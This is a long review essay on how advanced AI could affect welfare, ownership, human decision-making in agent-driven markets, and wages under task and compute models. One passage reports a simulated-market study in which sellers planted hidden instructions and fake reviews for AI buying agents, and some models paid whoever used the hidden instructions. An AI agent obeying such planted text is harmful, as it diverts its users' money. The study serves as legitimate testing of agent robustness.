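Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, argues that we already know the remedy and needn't search for new policies, since welfare states have long supported people who don't work. In a typical rich country, about half the population has no job at any given time, counting children, students, carers, disabled people and pensioners. Jacobin's *The Solution to AI-Driven Job Displacement Is a Robust Welfare State* (2023) likewise attributes much of the harm from losing a job to weak welfare states and policies that neglect workers. Epoch AI notes that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose work employers value little, above all the elderly, and that these transfers need not end.

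Pensioners are good evidence that a person can be secure without being needed, but weaker evidence that a whole population can be. They have paid taxes for decades, and many have working children who would otherwise have to support them. Most taxpayers also expect to draw a pension one day, so they are protecting their own future when they vote for pensions.

A basic income would depend on far fewer taxpayers if AI displaced most workers. Imagine 100 people who share the proceeds of a 30% income tax equally. At first, 60 of them earn $50,000 each and the others earn nothing. Everyone receives $9,000, and each earner pays $6,000 more in tax than they get back. Then AI takes over the work, and two owners receive $5 million each while the other 98 people earn nothing. The payment rises to $30,000, which is a large gain for people who had no job before but less than the $44,000 each earner used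 to have after tax and the payment. The two owners now fund the whole scheme, and neither expects ever to need it.

In a healthy democracy the 98 would outvote the two, but several writers doubt that the democracy would stay healthy. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* predicts that a basic income would not last, because mass exclusion from productive work would erode people's skills, widen differences in status and weaken their attachment to democracy. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* warns that by the time governments need to redistribute the wealth from AI, the people who control it may be too powerful to tax. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government hands out everyone's income, citizens come to depend on it more just as they lose their leverage over it.

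City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* compares an AI-funded basic income with American welfare before the reforms of the 1990s and predicts that it would trap people in idleness, crime and drug use. But that welfare went to a poor minority in a society where most people worked. The comparison may not hold in a society where hardly anyone could find a job and nobody lost benefits by taking one.

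### How owners lose their position

Shares avoid some of the weaknesses of a government payment, but only if people can keep them and the shares remain important. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) argues that ownership alone would not make people a class of rentiers, living well off the AI economy while contributing little or nothing to it. He grants that people could end up in this position, and that it may even be close to the best outcome for them.

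Kulveit and colleagues recount the example of the English landed aristocracy. Landowners were rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy grew. This happened without anyone confiscating their estates, because the new wealth was in factories and railways, and land became a smaller share of total wealth.

A citizen with shares in every company would be better placed than a duke with nothing but farmland, because part of her wealth would be in whatever was growing fastest. This seems to me the best reply to Millidge, but it has limits. The fastest-growing companies may be private, in which case an ordinary index fund would not hold them. Owners who live off their capital also fall behind those who reinvest. Suppose that capital everywhere earns 12% a year. A citizen spends a third of her return, so her wealth grows by 8%, while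 other owners reinvest everything. Her share of all capital then shrinks each year:

share after *t* years = starting share × (1.08 ÷ 1.12)^*t*

After 30 years she is ten times as rich, but her share of the world's capital has fallen to about a third of what it was. She has been disempowered in relative terms, even though no one has cheated her.

Ownership may not bring much control in the meantime. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate that let it sign contracts, apply for loans and pass limited powers to other AI systems. This is meant to let courts trace an AI system's actions to a human owner and to the company's assets. But the owner could easily end up collecting the profits and answering the lawsuits while the AI manager made the decisions.

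People could also find it hard to move up in a world where income comes from ownership. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a forecast from the blog No Set Gauge, whose best case is a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone would live well, but people born with little capital could not work their way up, because work would pay almost nothing. Equal grants of capital would help, provided each new generation received them.

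### What is left of the argument

The claim that governments serve people partly because they need them holds up, but need is not the only reason. Oil money seems to have helped autocrats stay in power, but it did not undo democracy in Norway, so habits and institutions must matter too. The claim that AI can end governments' dependence on people is a forecast about which work will stay essential, and the political evidence cannot settle it.

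If the forecast is right, strikes and boycotts will lose most of their force, but votes need not. Votes would become much less secure if governments automated their armies and police, but a legislature could forbid that while still allowing offices and factories to automate. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why influence lost in one place might be lost in others, but they do not show that it must be, especially if people see it coming. *The political-economic risks of AI* treats a similar collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

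People can live well without being needed, as pensioners and shareholders show. But ownership protects income better than it protects influence, and a promise of future payments protects neither very well. The case for distributing voting shares is therefore stronger before people lose their jobs, while they can still use their bargaining power as workers to get the shares.

### What work provides besides pay

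Even a perfectly secure income might not replace everything people lose with their jobs. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of the workers valued their job mainly for the pay and benefits. A third mainly valued the work itself, for reasons such as purpose or learning, while 23% valued the company of others and 17% valued the status. These motives were spread evenly across income levels and between white- and blue-collar workers.

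Jacobs also asked how much guaranteed income, as a percentage of current pay, people would want before they quit. Most would leave for their full salary or less, but one in five would stay even if offered 120%, the highest amount in the survey. Low earners were about as likely as high earners to be in that group (21% versus 22%), so love of one's job is not limited to the well paid.

The typical worker who valued the work itself would stop working in exchange for 80% of their pay, and the typical worker who was there for the money would do so for 70%. Both would accept less money to stop working, which suggests that for most people the burdens of a job outweigh its non-monetary rewards. Jacobs puts more weight on the minority who would refuse, and concludes that a basic income might be necessary after a large loss of jobs but could fail to replace what they valued.

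The answers are hypothetical and may understate the loss. Someone who quits while their friends still work has chosen to leave and could perhaps go back. If AI took the job, they would have no such choice, and Gabriel's review found that choice matters a great deal to people's wellbeing. But some of what people value in work may be available elsewhere. In Jacobs's survey, people attached to their jobs for non-monetary reasons were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they had a guaranteed income and could no longer do their job.

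Another problem with cash compensation is that pay has only a weak connection with how meaningful people find their work, according to *What Makes Work Meaningful*, which draws on a 2024 survey of British workers. A payment based on lost salary would therefore give more to a bored high earner than to a low-paid care worker who loved her job.

Keeping the job would not necessarily preserve its meaning either. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which a public demonstration that a machine can do a task makes the human contribution seem less valuable, even if the person keeps doing it. A translator might keep her job and salary but feel that her work had little purpose. If Gans is right, rules that preserve jobs would protect people's pay better than their sense of purpose.

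It is unclear how much of this attachment is permanent. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, argues that before industrialisation people rarely thought of work as dignified or meaningful in itself, and that their place in a close-knit community defined them more than their occupation did. People might find meaning in community again, although Collier is uneasy about a world in which relationships are all anyone has left.

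For now, the public prefers guaranteed work to guaranteed income. TIME (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, a small sample for so many places, in which 52% preferred a world of guaranteed jobs and 39% one of guaranteed income. In an American poll that Bruenig cites, 54% wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% favoured direct income support. Respondents quoted in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* associated jobs with purpose and social connection, and a guaranteed income with freedom. But people who want jobs may also want a share of the machines. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti found that Americans preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, and that when asked who should own robots and AI systems, they most often chose every citizen, in equal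 shares.

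## How speed and cost shift decisions from people to agents

People can stop making economic decisions even if nobody takes those decisions away, because asking them may become too slow and expensive. Agents make each transaction cheaper, so companies make more and smaller transactions. Human approval, once a minor part of a deal's cost, can then become most of it, and a company that requires approval may lose business to one that doesn't.

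### From a few large orders to many small ones

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has costs. Someone has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents could do all of this for very little. They also expect agents to bargain more patiently than people, whose time is scarce. An agent can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. For example, it could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027.

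A standard formula from inventory management gives an idea of how transactions multiply as they get cheaper. Say a company uses 10,000 boxes a year, and each box in stock costs $1 a year to store. Large orders fill the warehouse, while small orders have to be placed more often. The cheapest compromise is:

boxes per order = √(2 × boxes used per year × cost of placing an order ÷ yearly cost of storing a box)

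If staff time makes each order cost $50 to place, the company should buy 1,000 boxes at a time, ten times a year. If an agent cuts that cost to half a cent, the company should buy 10 at a time, 1,000 times a year.

Now suppose that a person paid $30 an hour must approve each order. Each approval takes one minute, so it costs 50 cents, which is 99% of the cost of placing an order. The company would order about 100 times a year and spend about $100 on ordering and storage combined, compared with $1,000 before it had an agent and $10 with an agent and no approver. It can therefore keep the approver and still get about nine-tenths of the savings. The remaining $90 is a small amount for a company that spends thousands of dollars on boxes.

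The pressure to drop approval is stronger when transactions can be made smaller. The cost of sending a lorry limits how small an order of boxes can sensibly be. Data and computing time, which agents buy through x402 for a few cents, have no such limit.

### How many decisions a person can make

A reviewer who spends one minute on each trade can review 480 in an eight-hour day. A market with a million trades a day would need about 2,083 reviewers, who would cost $500,000 a day, or 50 cents per trade. If a company makes a 1% profit on each trade, the review costs more than the profit on any trade below $50.

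Delay is a separate problem, because trades arrive irregularly and queues build up. For one reviewer and random arrivals, queueing theory gives a simple approximation:

average delay in hours = 1 ÷ (decisions the reviewer can handle per hour − decisions arriving per hour)

If a reviewer can handle 60 decisions an hour and 54 arrive, the average decision takes ten minutes, including time in the queue. If 59 arrive, it takes an hour. With only 30 arrivals, the reviewer is idle half the time and the average is still two minutes. A company that wants quick approvals must therefore pay for a lot of idle time.

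Companies can reduce these costs by asking less of reviewers. Checking one trade in a hundred would cut the number of reviewers from 2,083 to 21. Reviewers could also approve trades in batches, but approving 1,000 trades in a minute leaves an average of 60 milliseconds for each. These shortcuts may be sensible, depending on how much mistakes cost, but they leave agents to decide nearly all the trades.

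People face a similar limit as workers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which AI agents bid for work. When agents could do more jobs at once, more of the work went to those with the best reputations. The work was spread more evenly when there were more types of job. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one participant gets everything, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. The simulation didn't include people. But human freelancers often get work because better ones are busy, and that wouldn't happen if the better ones were agents that could copy themselves to take on more jobs.

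### Agents that take the first offer

Speed matters even more if agents buy from whoever replies first. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built mostly by researchers at Microsoft. Some agents acted for customers and others for businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other. They ran the market at two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay for one.

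Bansal and colleagues valued each purchase as follows:

benefit to the customer = value of the order × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a cheap meal at a restaurant without live music counted as a loss. When the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses, the best agents, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the best possible result on this measure, which is a good reason for customers to use an agent.

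The agents were much worse at comparing offers. They took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was smaller in the least biased case, in which GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A restaurant owner who reads each request before replying would usually lose to software in such a market, even with better food at a lower price.

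Customers also did worse when the search tool returned more businesses. With 100 results instead of three, their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the extra results led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

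Some agents were also easy to manipulate. Bansal and colleagues had businesses put fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to AI systems in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used hidden instructions.

These were artificial markets with 2025 models, and newer models may be less likely to accept the first offer. A marketplace could remove much of the advantage of replying first by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together. That would help a slow business, but the customer's agent would still choose.

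### Whether AI buyers prefer AI-written offers

People who reply in time may still lose out if AI buyers favor AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five AI models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. They used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and showed each pair in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions much more often than people did.

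| Item | How often AI models chose GPT-4's text | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap was smaller for text by the older GPT-3.5, and it disappeared for films. The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 research assistants.

Both descriptions were of the same item, so the experiment is about advertising and does not show that AI buyers avoid things made by people. A carpenter could solve the problem by having an AI model write her advert. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax" on people who would otherwise write their own. They also suggest, more speculatively, that agents may come to deal mainly with one another and gradually push people out.

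Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may not have been responding to authorship. The carpenter's advert fails either way, but if AI buyers are responding to style, a marketplace cannot protect human sellers by hiding who wrote each advert.

Models seem to share this taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model especially favoured its own text. The estimated effect was two percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the analysis would very probably have detected an effect of five points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. A seller may therefore need only one AI-written advert to appeal to every buyer's agent. Żatuchin runs a company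 that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the data are public.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still do not match people at every kind of work. Epoch AI tested newer models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models compared in November met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A client may therefore still get better work from a freelancer, if the hiring agent can recognise it. An agent that judged offers by their style could turn down a freelancer who would have done the job better.

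### How algorithms replaced floor traders

Stock trading has already gone through this change. In January 2005, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still handled most of its orders, and a small order took ten seconds on average. The exchange carried out 79% of the trading in the stocks it listed. By October 2009, it had automated most of its trading and filled a small order in 0.7 seconds, but its share of trading in those stocks had dropped to 25% as business moved to electronic rivals.

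These figures come from the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. The release also shows that daily trades in those shares rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the average trade fell from 724 shares to 268. At one minute each, approving 22.1 million trades a day would take about 46,000 people.

The floor lost business because of a rule change as well as its slower speed. Under the old rule, if the floor was showing a better price, an electronic market often had to send the order there and wait for a person to reply. The SEC adopted a new rule in 2005 that protected a price only if computers could trade on it immediately. The old rule had partly shielded slow human traders from electronic competition, and the SEC replaced it because the delay hurt other investors.

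Banks also replaced traders with software. Nanette Byrnes reported in *MIT Technology Review* (2017) that Goldman Sachs had employed 600 traders on its US stock desk in New York in 2000 and had two left. About 200 computer engineers supported the software that did most of the trading. People still decide what many funds should own, but software usually decides when to buy it and in what quantities.

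Investors gained from much of this. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld's *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) found that algorithms reduced the cost of trading large companies' shares. But Hendershott and Moulton's *Automation, Speed, and Stock Market Quality* (2011) found that immediate trades became more expensive when the New York Stock Exchange automated, though prices also became more accurate.

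### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the sequence of events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Prices were already falling when an investment company set an algorithm to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm factored in trading volume but not price, and it finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size, for which the company combined algorithms with manual trading, had taken more than five hours.

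High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The algorithm treated this trading as a sign that it could sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and the contracts' price soon began to recover.

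Tomašev and colleagues say that trading algorithms triggered the crash, and treat it as a warning about economies of AI agents. But Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although they made it worse. The algorithm that started the heavy selling was crude, and a person had chosen its settings. The crash is therefore good evidence that ordinary instructions can interact harmfully at high speed, but weaker evidence that sophisticated software will act against its users' interests.

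Within minutes, people could do little except withdraw from the market. Their main decisions came later, when the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices far from normal, including some at a penny a share.

### Slowing the machines down

If speed pushes people out, an obvious remedy is to slow the market down. Economists have worked out in detail how to do this for share trading, though mainly for a different purpose.

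Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. Say a trader is offering a share at $10.00 when news raises its value to $10.05. Ten high-frequency traders try to buy it at the old price, while the seller tries to cancel the offer. Whoever is first wins, even by a millionth of a second, so the seller has only one chance in eleven if all are equally fast. Sellers protect themselves by charging everybody a little more.

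Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), argue that the race for speed results from a flaw in the market's rules. They studied a fund in New York and a futures contract in Chicago that both track the same index of American shares. When one price moved, the other briefly lagged, and whoever traded first could make a nearly certain profit. Competition made traders faster, cutting the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the average profit they took from other investors each time stayed about the same.

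Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them all at a single price. In the example above, the seller has time to cancel, and if the offer remains, the ten buyers have to outbid one another until the price reaches about $10.05. Being first in the batch brings no advantage. A faster trader gains only if news arrives so late in the interval that slower traders cannot react before it ends:

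share of the time when speed helps = the fast trader's lead ÷ the time between auctions

With a lead of a tenth of a millisecond and auctions every 100 milliseconds, speed helps 0.1% of the time.

An exchange can also use a speed bump, a short delay on incoming orders. The American exchange IEX sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay gives IEX time to update certain resting orders before a fast trader can exploit an outdated price.

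*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) found that such races made up about 20% of trading in the largest London shares, and estimated that ending them would cut one measure of trading costs by 17%. But neither remedy gives people time to take part. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is more than twice the time between the proposed auctions and about 700 times the IEX delay.

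Other rules can change how agents compete without slowing them. In the simulation by Chiu and colleagues, agents undercut one another when they could see the previous round's winning prices. When those prices were hidden, they bid higher and spent more time improving their skills. Hiding prices would be useful to a market designer concerned about quality, but it too left every decision to the agents.

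### What interval would bring people back

The same formula gives a rough answer for people. Suppose a person takes 60 seconds to read a piece of news and change a bid, while an agent does so almost instantly.

| Time between auctions | Share of the time when the agent's speed helps |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | All of it |
| 5 seconds | All of it |
| 5 minutes | 20% |
| 1 hour | 1.7% |
| 1 day | 0.07% |

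A market would therefore need intervals of at least several minutes, and preferably an hour or more, for people to compete on speed. Regulators use pauses of similar length in emergencies. Since the flash crash, a sharp move in a single American share can halt its trading for five minutes, and a steep fall in the whole market can halt all share trading for 15 minutes. These pauses give people time to look for an error or find the money to buy, but they happen too rarely to give people a regular part in trading.

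More time would not be enough, though. With hourly auctions, a million trades a day would still require 2,083 reviewers, and each review would still cost 50 cents. An agent could also read far more in that hour than a person can. Stock exchanges already hold a daily auction at the close of trading, and index funds, which buy whatever the index contains, are among its biggest users.

Taiwan's stock market is a further warning, because individuals did most of the trading there in the late 1990s and most of them would have been better off trading less. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), by Barber, Lee and colleagues, found that trading cost individuals 3.8 percentage points of return a year, while institutions gained. Individuals lost money even though high-frequency trading had not yet taken off and the exchange matched orders in periodic auctions. It used these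 auctions for many years, most recently every five seconds, and switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

Slower auctions are more promising for large, infrequent decisions, such as buying a house or choosing a supplier for a year. An hour's wait adds little to the cost of such a purchase, and a person's judgement may be worth much more than 50 cents. In financial markets, an investor who needs to sell would risk a price change during the hour. An exchange that adopted hourly auctions alone would probably lose that investor to a faster rival, as the New York floor did.

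### Keeping agent markets partly separate

Governments could let agents trade quickly among themselves and control how that trading affects everyone else, instead of slowing every market. Tomašev and colleagues call such a market a sandbox. Making it less permeable, or more separate from the rest of the economy, would make a crash inside it less likely to spread. But complete separation would make the market useless, because agents eventually have to deliver something to people.

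One of their proposals is a special currency for agents. Agents could bargain with it thousands of times a second, while people supervised its exchange for ordinary money. People would then review a few large exchanges instead of every trade. Suppose 10,000 companies each let their agents trade all day and convert the balance once, in the evening. At one minute per conversion, 21 reviewers could check them all in eight hours, even if the agents had made a million trades. But the reviewers would see only the totals, so they could stop a suspicious payment but would have no say in what the agents had bought or from whom.

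Problems inside the sandbox could also spread outside it. If a bank accepts agent currency as security for an ordinary loan, a crash in the agent market becomes a problem for the bank. And the more business moves inside the sandbox, the more ordinary people and companies depend on what happens there.

A separate market could still be unfair. Tomašev and colleagues expect personal assistants to negotiate constantly over small everyday things, in something like high-frequency trading. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users. Small advantages could add up over thousands of negotiations, so people with cheap assistants might steadily lose money to people with expensive ones.

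Nobody can set the permeability of an agent economy alone, because it results from the choices of many companies, customers and governments. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 1973 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling about ice hockey players. Players went without helmets because wearing one put them at a slight disadvantage, although many would have voted for a rule that made everyone wear one. A company that keeps its agents behind a strict boundary is similarly at a disadvantage if its competitors do not.

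Donnat gives a hypothetical example of how the boundary might weaken. A financial start-up runs a trading agent that may buy only shares, within fixed limits, and needs a person's approval for any large trade. Under pressure from competitors, the managers drop the limits and the approval step and let the agent trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The firm's staff still have to sign those contracts, which keeps the risk contained. Then a government allows automated systems to enter binding contracts, and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, begin to accept trades directly from agents. The agent can now take on debts faster than anyone can check them.

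Donnat proposes making access depend on how the agent works. For example, an agent that can create and direct other agents might get ordinary payment services but no credit unless a verified person also signs. Banks and payment networks would need a way to check an agent's design, which its maker might lie about. They would also all have to apply the same conditions, or agents would go to whichever network had the loosest ones.

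Companies can coordinate in this way, but so far they have done so mainly to open the boundary. Bansal and colleagues note that Google developed a payment protocol for agents with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses digitally signed "mandates" that record what an agent may buy. These companies could require a new signature for large purchases, but each earns more when agents buy more.

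## What economic models predict for wages and the labour share

A company that lets agents make its decisions may also let them do its work. Economists' predictions of how this would affect pay range from wages that rise forever to a labour share close to zero. They differ mostly because of a few assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how plentiful compute will become.

### The labour share so far

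For much of the twentieth century, economists treated the labour share as roughly constant. John Maynard Keynes called its stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and Nicholas Kaldor later listed it among the facts that any theory of growth should explain.

The labour share has looked less constant since then. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in which the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Economists have variously blamed new technology, globalisation, the rise of dominant companies, weaker unions and demographic change. The Bureau's quarterly series for businesses outside farming, which uses a different method, was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

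Part of the fall in the labour share may be statistical. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the decline in the headline American figure came from the way statisticians split self-employed people's income between labour and capital. Statisticians also now treat spending on software and research as investment instead of a running cost, which adds to measured income from capital. Dongya Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that without this change there was almost no long-run decline.

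The size of the decline also depends on the dates and countries chosen. In the longer series that Autor and Kausik use in their own calculations, the American labour share fell by only 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019, or about 6% in total. The Bureau's figures fall by 14% in half that time. In the eleven other rich countries they studied, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. Even the steepest of these declines is far smaller than those some models predict for AI.

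### Automation and new tasks

Most economic research on automation now uses the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. In this model, production consists of many tasks, and companies assign each one to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply.

In a hypothetical economy, spending is split equally across 100 tasks. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so the labour share is 60%. If companies automate ten more tasks, the share drops to 50%, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call displacement. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for people in the remaining tasks. In this example, wages rise only if output per worker grows by more than 20%, because workers now receive five-sixths of their former share. A self-checkout till that is barely cheaper than a cashier would probably not raise output enough to increase wages.

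New tasks can restore the labour share. If ten new tasks that only people can do replace ten automated ones, the share returns to 60%. If the new tasks are added to the old ones instead, it takes 25, since people would then do 75 of 125 tasks. History gives some grounds for optimism. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that over the previous three decades displacement had sped up and the creation of new tasks had slowed.

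AI might also do the new tasks from the start. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, quotes an argument by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner about prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models. The job is new, but it consists of things people did long before AI: deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If AI can do each of these, a new job that combines them gives people no lasting protection.

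### Whether some work is always too hard

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh break work down into very small tasks, rank them by complexity and assume that AI can do all tasks up to a level that rises over time. The model's predictions depend on whether the complexity of tasks has an upper limit.

Suppose the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises by ten points a year. If the hardest task people do is rated 100, AI can do everything within ten years, labour is no longer scarce and wages collapse. But if a tenth of all tasks are harder than 100, a hundredth are harder than 10,000, and the pattern continues without limit, there is always some work that only people can do. Wages may then rise forever, provided enough hard tasks remain. They can still fall temporarily if companies automate faster than they build up capital, because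 displaced workers then compete for too little work.

Korinek and Suh take the upper limit seriously mainly because the human brain has finite computing capacity. But people also use tools and work in teams, so the capacity of one brain may not be the right limit. Nottingham hopes that AI could extend what people can do, but accepts Trammell's reply that high wages give companies more reason to automate the remaining work.

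### An economy that can run on compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, and asks how people would then be paid. People, computers or both can do each kind of work:

work completed = hours that people work + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one hour)

If it takes 20 units of compute to replace an hour of bookkeeping, three hours of a bookkeeper's time plus 100 units of compute produce eight hours' worth of bookkeeping. Other work may need far more or far less compute.

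Restrepo's two main assumptions are that the compute needed to replace a person is finite for every kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and even therapy. An AI therapist may lack the human touch, but it could offer the combined skill of the world's best therapists at any hour. Matching a human therapist might take a great deal of compute, but the amount would still be finite.

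The model also includes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work is necessary for output to keep growing. If the amount of it stayed fixed while the economy grew, its value would rise without limit. Restrepo suggests that producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order may all be bottlenecks. Supplementary work adds value, but its scarcity does not hold back growth. His possible examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

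In the long run, AI does all the bottleneck work. If one part of it were left to people alone, everything else would grow with compute while that part did not, and its price would rise until companies found it worthwhile to use compute for it. People may continue to do bottleneck work alongside AI, but none of it depends on them any more. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it is never worth using compute for it.

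The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain by specialising even if one is better at making everything. People often reply on this basis that trade always leaves something for the weaker partner. In slides on the same model, Restrepo imagines AI making the bread and people making the wine. As compute grew, the economy would have more and more bread but no more wine, so it would do better to have AI make wine too.

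### Output as a sum

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, people and compute simply add to each other's output. In the simplest case:

output = compute + labour

Suppose output is labour plus compute, and labour stays fixed at 1. When compute is 1, output is 2 and the labour share is 50%. When compute is 100, output is 101 and the labour share is about 1%. But the wage is 1 in both cases, because a worker always adds 1 to output.

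Two other textbook formulas start from the same 50% and lead to very different places.

| Output | Labour share with compute at 1 | Labour share with compute at 100 | Wage with compute at 1 | Wage with compute at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compute + labour | 50% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| √(compute × labour) | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| compute × labour ÷ (compute + labour) | 50% | 99% | 0.25 | 0.98 |

In the second formula, more compute makes each worker more productive, so wages rise with output and labour's share of income does not change. In the third, labour is a severe bottleneck, so people end up with 99% of the income, but output rises only from 0.5 to 0.99, compared with 2 to 101 in the first. A high labour share may therefore be a sign that a shortage of labour is limiting output.

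If everyone stopped working when compute was at 100, output would fall by 1% under the first formula and to zero under the other two. The first result explains Restrepo's title. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

### What people earn in Restrepo's model

People still earn a wage, because compute is scarce and each worker saves some of it:

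wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

If a unit of compute costs $2 and it takes 20 units to replace an hour of bookkeeping, the bookkeeper earns $40 an hour. No employer would pay more, because the employer could buy the compute instead. People who do purely supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, or employers would already have automated the work. Such jobs could be secure and pleasant, but their pay would not keep up with a growing economy.

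Better algorithms don't necessarily reduce wages. If they halved the compute needed for every kind of work, a unit of compute would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so the bookkeeper would still earn $40. Her wage would fall if AI improved faster at bookkeeping than at everything else.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose 100 workers used to earn $100 between them and would earn only $90 in the new economy. Ten typical workers could leave and make $10 worth of goods the old way, while the AI economy would lose only $9. In a competitive economy someone would take that $1 gain, so total pay cannot have fallen to $90.

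Restrepo acknowledges an important gap in the proof. The ten workers may need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The total of wages and income from land would still rise, but this would do little for a worker who owns no land. Even where the proof holds, it covers only the total, so a bookkeeper's wages could fall while a plumber's rise.

Wages can even grow if AI does scientific research. In an extension of the model, the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of compute divided by a number that measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20% a year and that number is 2, technology improves by 10% a year. Output then grows by 30% a year, since the economy has both more compute and better technology. Better technology raises what each person produces by 10% a year, so wages grow at that rate too. The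 labour share still tends to zero, but workers could become far richer.

### How quickly it could happen

Before that limit is reached, wages depend on whether compute or algorithms are in short supply. If compute is scarce, companies automate only as they can afford to, and people move gradually into other tasks. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work almost at once. People whose work AI cannot yet do then earn a large premium, which disappears when their last task is automated. Workers would have little time to retrain, and little reason to start before the breakthrough.

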